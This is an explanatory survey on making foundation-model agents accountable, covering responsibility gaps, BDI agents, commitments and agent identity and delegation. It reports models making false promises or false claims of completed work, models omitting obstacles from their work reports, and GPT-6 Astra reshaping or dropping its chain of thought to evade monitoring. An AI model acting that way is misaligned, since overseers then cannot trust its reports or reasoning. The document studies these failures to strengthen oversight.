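# Making Foundation-Model Agents Accountable: Agent Design, Norms, Institutions and the Attribution of Responsibility

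## What accountability asks of a foundation-model agent

Accountability for AI agents concerns who must explain what a software agent did, to whom, and what may follow if the explanation is inadequate. Most of the ideas come from ethics and the study of public administration, where scholars first asked these questions about officials. A foundation model is a large model that a developer has trained on broad data and that others adapt to many tasks; large language models are the best-known kind. An agent is a software system that pursues a goal over several steps and can act through tools, and here the word usually means one that runs on a foundation model. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. The developer builds the model or the agent, and the deployer puts it to use, though sometimes one company does both.

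### How a model becomes an agent

A language model by itself takes in text and produces a continuation. To make an agent, a developer puts the model inside a program that runs it repeatedly. The program gives the model a system prompt, which is a standing set of instructions from the developer or deployer, along with the user's request and a list of tools, such as web search, database queries or bank transfers. When the model's output contains a tool call, the program executes the call and adds the result to the model's next input. Memory, a store of notes and earlier results, carries information between steps or sessions. A tool may be another agent, to which the first hands over part of its task and often part of its authority. The delegation chain is the sequence of principals, agents and tools through which a task and its authority pass. A multi-agent system is a group of agents that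 interact, whether they serve one owner or many.

An agent's run is harder to answer for than a single output, which a person can check before acting on it. In a run, the error may occur at the fourth step and the harm at the thirtieth, and nobody may have read either. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) considers a harmful action after 30 reasoning steps and 12 tool calls. It traces a chain from the developer's model and prompt through the operator's configuration, the user's query, the agent's steps and the external tools to an action that nobody can reverse. No link in this chain is obviously responsible, and an attacker can design an attack to spread responsibility as widely as possible. Inspecting the model at one step helps little, because the reason for that step may lie anywhere earlier in the run.

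The system may also have changed by the time anyone investigates. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies of accountability in language-model applications, notes that providers update weights, safety layers and system prompts after release, while deployers change the prompts and documents used with the model. The system a regulator inspects may therefore differ from the one running a week later.

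### Account-giver and account-taker

Scholars define accountability in many ways. Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, cite a review of 217 articles on non-governmental organisations that found 113 different conceptions of it. Schillemans (2013), in *The Public Accountability Review*, analysed 210 papers in six disciplines and came to suspect that social scientists overstate their disagreement. He seems to be right about the definitions that matter here, which share a core.

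*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) treats accountability as a social relation in which one party, the account-giver (Bovens's "actor"), must explain and justify its conduct to another, the account-taker (the "forum"). The account-taker can question and judge that conduct, and the account-giver may face consequences. The account-taker need not be the account-giver's superior. Courts judge officials they did not appoint, and disciplinary tribunals judge doctors. This matters for agents because the person an agent harms is often not its principal.

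Schillemans divides the accountability process into three phases, which Cranefield and Oren apply to software. In the information phase, the account-giver reports on its conduct and performance. In the debate phase, the account-taker assesses the report and asks for more information, and the account-giver answers and defends what it did. In the judgment phase, the account-taker reaches a verdict and decides whether to impose a sanction. Some scholars would leave sanctions out of the definition of accountability. Bovens includes the possibility of consequences, even if no one imposes them, because without it the account-giver is merely volunteering information.

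A sanction is also only one possible remedy. Gibbons, whose work on social accountability Cranefield and Oren draw on, lists four. In redress, the most common, the responsible body corrects the error or otherwise delivers what the person had a right to. Compensation pays for the harm, and sanctions penalise those responsible. A guarantee of non-repetition takes longer, since it changes the rules, training or monitoring that let the failure happen.

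The word "account" can mean a record or a justification, and an agent can supply both. The first meaning comes from the steward's books, which an auditor checks against fixed standards, and the second from the speeches in which Athenian officials justified their conduct before a public assembly. An agent's log resembles the books, and a language model can also generate a justification on request. But Chaturvedi and colleagues stress that fluency is not a reliable sign that a statement has any support, so an account-taker who enters the debate phase without the log can judge only by a justification that may be unsupported.

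### Neighbouring terms

Transparency is the availability of information about a system or its maker to outsiders. It contributes to accountability but is not the same thing. In the Netherlands and Britain, school inspectors published their reports on individual schools online. Bovens (2007) found little evidence that many parents acted on the full reports, although head teachers increasingly felt obliged to account for themselves in public. The arrangement often lacked an account-taker with the power to judge and impose consequences.

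A system is explainable if people can understand why it behaved as it did. Cranefield and Oren give a hypothetical example in which a delivery robot in an earthquake-relief operation runs into an obstacle missing from its map. The human operator asks why it had not requested a new aerial survey. The robot replies that its rule allowed a request only when the map was at least a day old, and the map was two hours old. This explanation is complete, but accountability begins when the operator acts on it by lowering the limit to one hour for earthquakes and sending a drone with the missing supplies.

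Auditability means producing and keeping enough trustworthy evidence for an auditor to judge compliance and assign responsibility. Many logs do not meet this standard. Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, describes a payment that a fraud model scores at 0.72, just below the 0.75 threshold for human review. The payment goes through and later proves fraudulent. A record of the score and the approval shows that the procedure ran, but to judge whether the procedure was sound, an auditor also needs the threshold, the path through the rules and the reasons for choosing that threshold. Solozobov's argument is analytical and has not been tested on live systems, but the distinction does not depend on such a test. An account-taker must still use the fuller record to hold anyone to account.

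Responsibility can be forward-looking, as a duty to see to a task, or backward-looking, as a link between someone's conduct and an outcome. In an example from Dubnick, repeated by Cranefield and Oren, a passenger leaves the seat between two strangers empty, and they start talking and eventually marry. The passenger is in a sense responsible for the marriage, but nobody will call him to account for it. Someone can also be accountable for a mistake without being responsible for it, as when a minister answers to parliament for an error by a civil servant he has never met.

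Liability is a legal duty to bear the consequences, usually by paying. In many countries an ombudsman cannot impose formal sanctions but still secures redress, so accountability can work without liability. A courier company that pays a fixed sum for every lost parcel but never tells anyone what happened to it is liable without being accountable.

### Many hands and the responsibility gap

Dennis Thompson, a political theorist, named the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980): so many officials contribute in so many ways to a government's decisions that it is hard to ascribe moral responsibility to any of them. In *Designing Responsibility* (2017) he shows why both obvious responses fail. If we punish individuals, we may punish people who could not have prevented the outcome. If we blame only the organisation, its members are all equally guilty or all excused,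 whatever each one did. He also rejects the excuse that someone else would have done it anyway, because if we accept it from one person we must accept it from everyone, and then no one is responsible. Braham and van Hees distinguish a responsibility void, in which no contributor is responsible for the outcome, from fragmented responsibility, in which different contributors are responsible for different features of it. The phrase "many hands" tends to blur the two. Software agents add more contributors. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) counts among the influences on an agent's conduct the system prompt, the user's prompt, the model's own generated text, tool calls and other agents.

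The responsibility gap is a separate problem, and it can arise even with a single machine and a single owner. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the principle that we may hold a person responsible only for what she can control. An ordinary machine satisfies this principle because the operator can learn from the manual how it will behave, so control passes from manufacturer to operator. Matthias contrasts this with a vehicle on Mars that learns from the terrain it crosses and then drives into a hole. The operator didn't command it to go there. The programmer wrote a sound algorithm, and the decision depended on images that the vehicle stored only after landing. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over a growing class of machine actions to take responsibility for them, and that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or find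 a new way to deal with the gap.

Matthias's argument assumes that the machine changes its own rules while in use. The weights of a deployed foundation model often stay fixed between updates, but memory, retrieved pages and messages from other agents all shape what the agent does next, so its behaviour is still hard to predict. The argument is weaker where it infers from unpredictable conduct that nobody is responsible. Matthias himself allows that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling a learning machine without proper warning of its dangers. Thompson goes further, arguing that an executive can be responsible for a subordinate's act without having foreseen it, provided she should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable. This standard closes much of the responsibility gap, but not for harms of a kind that nobody could reasonably have expected.

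*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) makes a much stronger claim. It proves, within a formal model, that once autonomy passes a computable threshold, there may be no one with both enough causal involvement and enough knowledge to bear meaningful responsibility. How far this result applies outside the model depends on whether responsibility requires as much knowledge as the model assumes. Thompson's standard requires less, because it is based on what someone should have known.

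### A payment that goes wrong

The following invented example will recur. A firm uses a planning agent to arrange a payment to a supplier. The planning agent requests the supplier's bank details from a search agent that another company runs. The search agent returns a false account number. The firm's checking agent is supposed to verify such details but fails to do so. The payment agent then sends 40,000 euros to the false account.

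No agent in the story needs to have had a bad aim. Hu, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop Reducing Responsibility in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems to Local Alignment* that making each agent behave well by itself does not make the system behave well. One of their reasons fits this case closely. When one agent produces false information and others accept it, each repetition reinforces the error and makes it harder to detect. When the number reaches the payment agent, it looks like a detail that two other agents have already handled.

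Bovens describes four ways in which an account-taker can cope with many hands. It can treat the organisation as a single actor, call the head to answer for everyone below, pick any member to answer for the whole, or judge each member by his own contribution. Treating the organisation as one actor avoids the search for individuals, and *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) takes corporate law, which places liability on the firm, as evidence that the problem of agent collectives is tractable. In the payment case, though, there are two companies, and neither has a head who commands the other's agents. Two agents that meet for one transaction do not form a firm. Making any participant answer for the whole would be quick and, as Bovens says of the same strategy among officials, hard to square with ordinary ideas of guilt. That leaves judging each contribution, which is the fairest course and needs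 by far the most evidence. An investigator would have to establish:

1. Which agents took part, and for which principal did each one act?
2. Who gave the payment agent authority to send 40,000 euros to this account, and with what limits?
3. What did each agent receive, produce and do, in what order, and can an outsider trust the records?
4. Where did the false number come from: a page that a fraudster planted, an outdated entry, or the search agent's model?
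5. What rules applied to each agent? Did anyone require the checking agent to compare the number with an independent source?
6. Which steps, had they gone differently, would have stopped the transfer?
7. What did the people behind each agent know, what should they have known, and what could they have changed?
8. Who owes an explanation to whom, and which remedy fits?

The sixth question has more than one answer, since a correct number, a proper check or a refused payment would each have prevented the loss. Thompson advises describing the outcome more narrowly in such cases. Saying "the firm paid an account that nobody had verified" instead of "the firm lost 40,000 euros" narrows the focus from everyone involved to whoever designed and supervised the check.

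### People who answer for agents, and agents that answer

The term "accountable agents" covers two projects. Most researchers currently aim to hold people to account for what agents do. They track, document and constrain the software so that a developer, deployer or user can answer for it. Cranefield and Oren instead propose agents that take part in accountability themselves, by giving accounts, demanding them from other agents and changing their plans in response. They illustrate the idea with a fictional earthquake scenario, offered as part of a research agenda.

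Bovens observes that in a parliamentary system accountability runs back along the chain of delegation, so each middle link both gives and takes accounts. A minister, for example, questions civil servants and then faces parliament. A planning agent could likewise question the search agent about its source and report to the firm, but it would need to know whom it was dealing with. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) concludes that responsibility in agentic systems is neither clearly attributable nor enforceable under current designs, and names verifiable identity and reliable authentication among the missing foundations.

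Software can more easily provide information or take part in debate than face judgment. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) considers agents with no human operator, and suggests ways for third parties and the state to hold accountable either the AI or an associated entity, such as an owner. In the payment case, there are owners on both sides. The search agent could explain where it found the number, and its operator could then correct it, but only a person or a company can pay back 40,000 euros.

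## Agents whose goals and commitments are written down

In most agents that run on a language model, the only record of why the agent acts is text, such as a prompt, a prose plan or some notes. An older kind of agent keeps its goals, information and promises in separate labelled stores, which a program consults before the agent acts. Researchers in multi-agent systems have built such agents since the 1990s, and some now want to build language models into them.

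### The case for a conventional agent with a model inside

*Agentifying Agentic AI* (Dignum and Dignum, 2025) starts from the ordinary engineering requirement that, to show that a whole system does what it should, a designer must be able to state each component's inputs and guaranteed outputs.

Their second premise is that a language model is not such a component, for two reasons. First, a model imitates what people would write in response to an input, so past good results do not guarantee future ones. An agent booking conference travel may choose flights that allow attendance at every session, then the next time book a return flight on the conference's last morning because the seat is on sale. Second, the model has learned from data and not from the world, so its output can fit the data and still be useless. If the person an agent is supposed to meet is busy, the agent may make an appointment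 with someone else who is free.

The third premise is that, when a system has fixed goals, a wrong action is in some sense worse than no action. An agent that stops will prompt its user, who can fix the problem at once. If it acts wrongly, other agents may build on the result, and the user may not notice until many steps later. Someone then has to work out which actions to undo. Dignum and Dignum conclude that designers should start with a conventional agent and let a model fill in specific parts, such as the practical details of a complex action. The model always supplies some result, and the agent checks that it is the right one.

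The paper reports no experiments, so its argument depends on its premises. The second is true but proves less than it seems to. Nobody can specify a human clerk either, yet firms hold clerks to account by limiting what they may sign and checking their work. An accountable system needs a guarantee about what gets past the check, whatever kind of component is being checked. This is close to what Dignum and Dignum recommend, but it relies almost entirely on the check. An agent can compare a flight with the conference dates by rule, but it cannot tell whether an account number is false from the number alone. The recommendation therefore works only where someone can state the right result in advance or name an independent source to compare it with. On the third premise, Dignum and Dignum allow that bad results may not matter much in some systems. Such results matter a great deal in the payment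 case, since a day's delay costs far less than 40,000 euros.

### The payment as beliefs, goals and plans

The best-known conventional design is the belief-desire-intention (BDI) architecture. Beliefs are the agent's information about the world, desires are the goals it could pursue, and intentions are the goals it has committed to and the plans it has adopted to achieve them. The names come from human psychology, but in the software all three are entries in a data store.

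AgentSpeak, a programming language that Rao developed for such agents, gives every plan the same form, which *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* (2025) sets out: a goal, the conditions under which the agent may use the plan, and a sequence of actions. A simplified plan for the payment agent might look like this:

```
+!pay(Supplier, Amount) :
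    account(Supplier, Number) & verified(Number) & within_limit(Amount)
    <- send(Number, Amount); store_receipt.
```

The agent considers this plan only when it has the goal of paying a supplier. It may adopt the plan only if it believes that it has the supplier's account number, that someone has verified the number and that the amount is within its limit. It then sends the money and stores the receipt.

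A language model can still do much of the work around such a plan. In the division of labour that *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) recommends, the model may propose beliefs and draft plans, but the surrounding program decides what to adopt. The program applies an adoption filter before a goal becomes an intention, monitors whether the grounds for the intention still hold during execution, and follows set rules about when to reconsider. For the payment, the cycle would leave these entries:

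| Step | What the program stores | What an auditor can read |
|---|---|---|
| Update beliefs | The account number, with the search agent as its source; a "verified" mark, with the checking agent as its source | Who supplied each fact, and when |
| Take on a goal | Pay this supplier 40,000 euros, at the planning agent's request | Whose request started the payment |
| Look for a plan | The plans that match the goal, and the result of each condition | Which conditions held, and which plans the agent passed over |
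| Adopt a plan | The intention, with any human approval | Who or what let the payment go ahead |
| Act and monitor | Each action and the bank's response | Whether the grounds still held when the money left |
| Reconsider | Any trigger, and whether the agent continued or stopped | Why the agent did not stop |

An auditor can query these entries instead of reading them all. *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (2025) supplies a formal vocabulary for doing so while the system runs. In this case, a query would show that the agent paid because it believed the number was verified, and that this belief came from the checking agent, which leads the investigator to the faulty check in one step. But if the checking agent runs on a model, nothing in the store shows why it reported a check it had not made. The explicit layer explains what the program did with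 its entries, but when a model wrote an entry, the layer can only limit the consequences of that entry.

### Messages and promises with fixed meanings

Suppose the planning agent asks the search agent, "Can you get us the supplier's bank details?" The search agent might look in its own records, search the web, or write to the supplier and mention who is asking. Dignum and Dignum give a more awkward case, in which someone who wants to avoid a visitor has his agent ask the host's agent what time the visitor will arrive. The host's agent should answer from its own information, and it should certainly not ask the visitor and explain who wanted to know.

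Agent communication languages such as KQML and FIPA-ACL avoid this ambiguity by labelling each message with the act it performs. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists inform, request, agree and propose among the labels. So a sender can use one label to ask what another agent already knows and a different label to ask it to find out. In *Semantics and Conversations for an Agent Communication Language*, Labrou and Finin defined the KQML labels by the "cognitive" states of the agents that use them and added rules for which messages may follow which.

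Definitions of this kind are hard for an account-taker to apply, because the firm cannot inspect what another company's agent believed. A commitment is easier to check because its terms are public. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) defines one as ⟨x, y, φ, α, ρ, δ⟩, meaning that debtor x owes creditor y the action α once the condition φ holds, within the period δ, unless the release ρ occurs. In the payment case, the search agent (x) might owe the firm (y) an account number copied from the supplier's signed contract (α) once the firm asks for it (φ), within an hour (δ), unless the firm withdraws the request (ρ). Supplying a number copied from a web page would breach the commitment, even if the number were right. If the search agent had only replied "Sure, here are the details", nobody could say what it had promised.

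Language models readily make promises, many of which they do not keep. Tang and colleagues studied chatbots that offer to send a reminder tomorrow even though they will not run again until the user writes. They gave models 293 requests of this kind with different sets of tools. With no tools and no description of their own limits, four open-weight models of 8 to 14 billion parameters failed in 45.9% of responses, either by promising what they could not do or by claiming to have done it. GPT-6.1 Sol, a frontier model from OpenAI, failed in 4.4%, though it judged its own answers. It avoided failure mostly by declining or asking questions. When a suitable tool was available, every model sometimes promised to act but did not call the tool. Telling the smaller models what they could and could not do removed nearly half of their failures when they had no tools, but none when they had a scheduler.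 A program that checked each promise against the available tools and had the model rewrite flagged replies worked better.

An agent that can keep a promise may still mishandle an attempt to cancel it. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, scripted a workplace chat in which an assistant promises a colleague, Alice, to do something once a condition holds, such as booking a room when the agenda is final. Only Alice, someone she names, or someone the operator's policy authorises may release the assistant from its promise. After Alice cancelled, Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, still carried out the promised action in 69% of runs. By contrast, the larger gpt-6.1-sol, without a stated policy, dropped the promise in 83% of runs when a colleague who had no authority to cancel it told it to.

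The researchers then gave five of the models a ledger in which to record each promise and any change to it. With the ledger alone, four of them almost never carried out cancelled promises. But the models also recorded a release in 42% to 85% of the runs in which the speaker had no right to give one, and they dropped more valid promises than before. With both the ledger and a paragraph on who may release a promise, gpt-6-luna reached 83% accuracy, compared with 49% with the paragraph alone. The other four improved by 4 to 10 points, which is within the margin of error. The setting is synthetic, but written records should also make agents in other settings act consistently with their entries, including false ones. The models in the experiment wrote their own ledgers, whereas a BDI program could refuse an entry from anyone without the right to make it. Stronger models may need less help, since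 gpt-6.1-sol reached 81% with the paragraph and no ledger.

### Agents that give and demand accounts

Cranefield and Oren describe an agent that prepares for later questions about its decisions. When it plans a task, it may prefer a plan that includes logging or follows recognised best practice. During the task, it decides what to record about the state of the world at each decision, the options it considered, its reasons and the results. Afterwards, an agent in the role of account-taker decides whether an inquiry is worth the resources and, if so, conducts it.

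Their earthquake scenario shows why one exchange may not be enough. The delivery robot met the unmapped obstacle on a detour, which it had taken to give way to a casualty-rescue robot on a narrow route. The operator questions both robots, accepts that the rescue had priority and traces the delay to the map. The operator then changes the rule about old maps, has the mapping drones fly more often for a week and postpones their maintenance checks to make time. A few days later, these changes cause several of the drones to stop working. The operator's supervisor opens an inquiry in which the operator, who took the first account, now has to give one. The operator had not asked a maintenance technician about the likely effects, and a new rule requires that consultation in future.

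Cranefield and Oren list twelve research challenges, several of which concern the standard of judgment. An account-taker should look for adequate rather than optimal performance. A taxi driver who estimates 20 to 30 minutes need not justify a 25-minute trip, even if 20 was possible. Agents also need some notion of best practice, or they could blame every failure on chance. For example, a city that built its drains for the worst rain in 20 years can defend that choice if they flood in the worst rain in 100. An agent would also have to weigh the consequences of a failure when deciding whether to pursue it. If the taxi arrives 31 minutes late, the decision may depend on whether the passenger missed an expensive flight.

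A complete record would overwhelm a human account-taker, so the agent has to select and summarise. Cranefield and Oren regard the right level of summary as an open question. An account-giver could also use the summary to leave out whatever counts against it, so the account-taker needs to be able to ask "why" questions and "what if" questions about how things would have gone under another rule. Researchers have already built dialogues in which a person debugs a BDI program by asking why it acted, but Cranefield and Oren think the counterfactual questions are necessary as well. Remedies also need care because each inquiry tends to add a procedure for everyone, including agents that never made the mistake. Other challenges include predicting the benefits of an inquiry, formalising the relevant norms and building shared testbeds.

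Part of this exists in software. In work that Cranefield and Oren review, Baldoni and colleagues extended JaCaMo, a platform for multi-agent programs, with agreements that record who owes whom an account and when the account-taker may ask for it. Their agents share a view of the task and report a sequence of events. That would suit the firm's own agents, but the search agent belongs to another company and has its own view of what it was asked to do. Cranefield and Oren's open-ended debate is meant for relationships like that.

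### Evidence from models inside explicit structures

There seems to be no published measurement from 2025 or 2026 of a complete BDI agent that contains a language model. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes two such designs, ChatBDI and NatBDI, but reports no scores for them. NatBDI stores beliefs as ordinary sentences and uses a language-inference model to check whether a plan's conditions follow from them. This makes plans easier to write, but it also means that the check on the condition guarding the payment depends on another model's inference.

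Experiments have tested only parts of the design, mainly plans. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three models declare a plan and then act step by step with the plan in view but nothing to enforce it. The agents completed the declared steps in order in 12% to 68% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark, and usually did much worse on long plans than on short ones. An auditor who treated the declared plan as a record of what such an agent did would often be wrong. When a program enforced the plan's structure, success rose from 48% to 92% on household tasks in the ALFWorld simulator and from 36% to 44% on software repairs. Some of the ALFWorld gain may come from extra attempts, because the structure that did best there runs several candidate plans and keeps the most promising result. The models were also poor at choosing which structure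 to use.

Checking an agent's plan can make its intermediate steps more reliable without improving its final success. *Prefix Executability* (2026) compares ReAct, a common design in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting, with an agent that validates its plan. On one set of tool-use tasks, ReAct had the highest final success, 0.69, but scored 0.48 on a measure of how reliably its intermediate steps could run, against 0.94 for the agent with validation. A buyer who looks only at final success would choose ReAct, but the agent with validation is more useful to an account-taker.

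Dignum and Dignum also claim that an explicit goal helps an agent recognise when to give up. A flight-booking agent with a defined search area can stop once it has tried every route in that area, and will not send someone from Amsterdam to Paris via Rome. Models without such a structure are bad at stopping. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) checked every action in 1,800 runs against a hidden formal model of the task. Whether they wrote out a whole plan or acted step by step, the systems recognised an impossible goal in fewer than 10% of the runs that had one. The best configuration solved 78% of the solvable tasks when models could write out a whole plan, but only 40% when agents had to act step by step. In the step-by-step runs, agents mostly acted without inspecting the current state, and most failures ended with an action that the state did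 not allow. One of the four models, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, is old. None of the systems had a conventional planner, so the study shows a need for explicit structure but does not show that it would help. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) comes closer to testing whether it helps. Its agents could query an explicit estimate of the current state and simulate the results of actions, and they completed more tasks in fewer steps than the same models without these tools.

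Hand-written structure does badly when the task departs from what its author expected. In *Toward Formalizing LLM-Based Agent Designs through Structural Context Modeling* (2026), an agent with a fixed explicit plan almost never succeeded once the environment became uncertain, only partly visible or irreversible. It did abandon hopeless attempts sooner than more adaptive agents, which counts in its favour on Dignum and Dignum's third premise. In Cranefield and Oren's scenario, a mapping drone passes its battery check but falls out of the sky in freezing weather, because the people who wrote the check, probably in a warm country, left out temperature. This failure is subtler, since a perfect record of the check would show that the drone followed its plan.

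In *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, Sterling (2026) gives the strongest guarantee so far, but it has the narrowest scope. He proves that if a domain is suitable and a human expert has first described it formally, runs of his agent design are correct by construction and leave every decision in a ledger that nobody can rewrite. His two examples are compliance in healthcare billing and the disclosure of security flaws, where people already follow written procedures. Open-ended tasks have no such formal description, but a firm that cannot write plans for everything its agents might do on the web can still write one for each way that money leaves its account.

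### A model's written reasoning as an account

Many models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A chain of thought needs no hand-written plans, can cover any task, and often appears to show why the model wrote a particular entry, which the explicit layer does not. Investigators already depend on this reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who led one inquiry into the July 2026 attack by OpenAI agents on the software platform Hugging Face, wrote that the work would have been much harder without these transcripts, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026).

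An agent's written plans and reasons may not cause its actions. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) cites studies in which an agent's plans and reasons for using a tool did not determine what happened and served as plausible justifications afterwards. A BDI condition does affect the action, because the program would not have sent the money if the condition had failed.

Written reasoning is also becoming less dependable in the newest models. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, reports a "substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models", as Gizmodo quotes it. Monitorability means how well a reader of the reasoning can detect misbehaviour. When told to alter its reasoning in OpenAI's tests, Astra complied 60.9% of the time in reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking,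 according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. In some successful simulated attacks Astra wrote no reasoning, so an investigator would have had only the tool calls.

In its September 2026 safety overview of Astra, OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from adversarial tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign of reasoning hidden inside innocent-looking text, and it judged Astra less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security restrictions. These qualifications matter, but the problem remains, because in one evaluation merely telling the model that a monitor was present could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately. People also choose their words when they know they are being observed, which is why auditors examine financial records as well as explanations.

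Tomek Korbak, who works at OpenAI, wrote that chain-of-thought monitoring "has no good substitute now", as The Stack reports. Future designs may make this monitoring even harder. Fortune (2026) reports that safety researchers were alarmed by Astra's use of looped Transformers, which pass data through the same layers repeatedly. The researchers feared that other companies would extend the technique until no human could read the reasoning steps, though they did not claim that it had necessarily made Astra's own reasoning harder to follow. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes monitors that look at actions as well as reasoning, with monitoring as one of several layers of protection.

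The same caution applies to a model's reports on finished work. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that both of these later models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles from reports on their work. A checking agent with that tendency might report that it had checked the supplier's number but omit that the bank's register was offline. The payment plan should therefore accept the register's reply, not the checking agent's report, as grounds for "verified".

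## Identifying agents and the people they act for

If a program accepts a bank register's reply as proof but not a checking agent's report, it needs a way to tell which of the two sent a message. Anyone who later investigates the payment must know which agents took part and who authorized them. Identifiers and credentials can supply these facts. An identifier distinguishes one agent from others. A credential is a signed statement about an agent, and a stranger can check who signed it.

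### What an identifier must connect

Suppose the false account number came from an agent called SupplierSearch. The firm could learn very little from the name alone. A useful identifier links the running instance, the underlying model, the deployer, the principal the agent acts for and the scope of the agent's authority. The firm can use the instance to find the records of that run, and the model to find other agents that may share the fault. The deployer is the company that can stop the agent and answer questions. The firm can check the scope to see whether the principal had permitted what the agent did.

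All of this can change while the name stays the same. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) points out that instances of one system can have different tools and behave differently because of their prompts. Two copies of SupplierSearch might share a name although only one can open the supplier's contract. The deployer might rewrite the system prompt overnight. After a restart, the agent might lose its memory or continue from its predecessor's, in which case an investigator would have to combine the logs of both. *AgentDID* (2026) therefore proposes that when two agents interact, each verifies the other's current state as well as its identity, including whether its context and capabilities are still valid.

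Identifiers are also easy to forge or steal. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) lists three threats from earlier work. An attacker can alter an identifier on its way to the recipient, invent one and attribute it to a respected company, or attach a genuine one to their own agent. The paper proposes covering both the identifier and the agent's output with a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. This stops an impostor from reusing the identifier with different output, but the signature will no longer match after even a harmless edit, such as a program removing the spaces from an account number.

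The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has asked industry whether an agent's identity should persist or be tied to a single task, as Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* reports. An investigator needs both a persistent identity, to check whether the same agent has supplied false numbers before, and a task identity, to find which run supplied the one under investigation.

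### Three ways to make agents visible

Chan and colleagues assess identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs as ways to give outsiders "visibility", meaning information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used. All three rely mainly on the deployer, which already sees all the inputs and outputs of the agents it runs.

| Measure | What it reveals | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | That an agent is involved, and possibly which one | The other party, the tool provider, other agents or a regulator, depending on the design |
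| Real-time monitoring | Breaches of clear rules, and unusual activity, as they happen | The deployer and the tool provider, which can step in |
| Activity log | What the agent received and produced, in more or less detail | The deployer and the tool provider, and investigators who obtain access |

An identifier can carry an agent card with information such as the agent's safety test results, its past incidents, the tools it can use and the people behind it. A regulator that received reports of an agent running a financial scam could match the identifier in the transactions to a card and ask the deployer to investigate or shut the agent down.

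Monitoring does not require storing a log, which matters to business customers who don't want a deployer to keep their data. But a monitor must act immediately, so it works best for clear limits. In the payment case, it could hold any transfer above 10,000 euros until a person approves it, but no simple rule would let it recognise a false account number. Some problems are visible only when several agents are observed together. Chan and colleagues give the example of price-fixing, which a monitor might detect from prices that move together.

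Logs help after the event, but each company's log covers only part of what happened. The firm's log would show that the number came from the search agent, and the other company's log might show which web page it came from. The bank would have a record only of the transfer. To reconstruct the full sequence, all three would have to cooperate and keep their logs long enough. Chan and colleagues do not call for immediate adoption of these measures, because the risks to privacy need more study.

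The scheme weakens when users run agents without a deployer. In 2024, Chan and colleagues expected deployers to account for a substantial share of agent activity, partly because the most capable models were available only through them. But people can download a model and run it on rented or private hardware, or combine systems from several deployers so that none of them sees the whole agent. Companies that rent out computing power could ask their largest customers to prove that they use identifiers and logs. That would catch someone who runs a vast number of agents, but an agent that makes one fraudulent payment uses too little computing power to be noticed.

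Tool providers have more leverage, since even a private agent needs a bank to move money. The bank could refuse any agent without a recognised identifier. Such an agent might then pose as a person on the bank's website, so the bank would also have to detect disguised software or demand proof of human identity for risky actions.

### Delegating the payment

NIST's *Back to the Future* (August 2026) warns that sharing passwords with agents has quickly become common and that it destroys accountability. If a finance manager shares her bank login with an agent, the bank can't tell her orders from the agent's. She could then deny an order she gave, and would struggle to prove it when an order wasn't hers.

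South and colleagues instead propose authenticated delegation, which lets a third party verify that it is dealing with an agent, that the agent represents a particular person and that this person has permitted the action. The design extends two widely used standards. OAuth 2.0 lets one online service use another on a person's behalf, as when a calendar reads an itinerary from an airline. OpenID Connect adds a way to confirm who the person is, through a service called an OpenID Provider.

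In the payment case, the manager first logs in to the provider and registers the planning agent. The system then uses three tokens, which are small signed files:

1. The provider issues a user ID token that identifies the manager.
2. An agent-ID token identifies the planning agent and can list its abilities and limitations.
3. The manager signs a delegation token, which refers to the other two and states what the agent may do on her behalf.

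An agent's listed limitations can matter as much as its identity. South and colleagues imagine a text-only medical agent that logs in to a patient portal with ordinary credentials. The portal treats it as a doctor and offers it a specialist's video, which it can't process. The agent makes its diagnosis without the video and adds a standard caveat that the doctor overlooks. If the agent's token had listed this limitation, the portal could have prompted a person to watch the video.

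The manager's token might permit one payment of up to 40,000 euros to this supplier before Friday evening. She could state these limits in ordinary language and let a model translate them into machine-readable rules for her approval. South and colleagues want the final rules to specify resources, such as accounts and databases, because conventional software can enforce such rules even if someone tricks the agent's model. The translation is a weak point because a reviewer may miss an error, and an attacker's text may lead the model to write rules that permit too much. South and colleagues leave tests of its reliability to future work.

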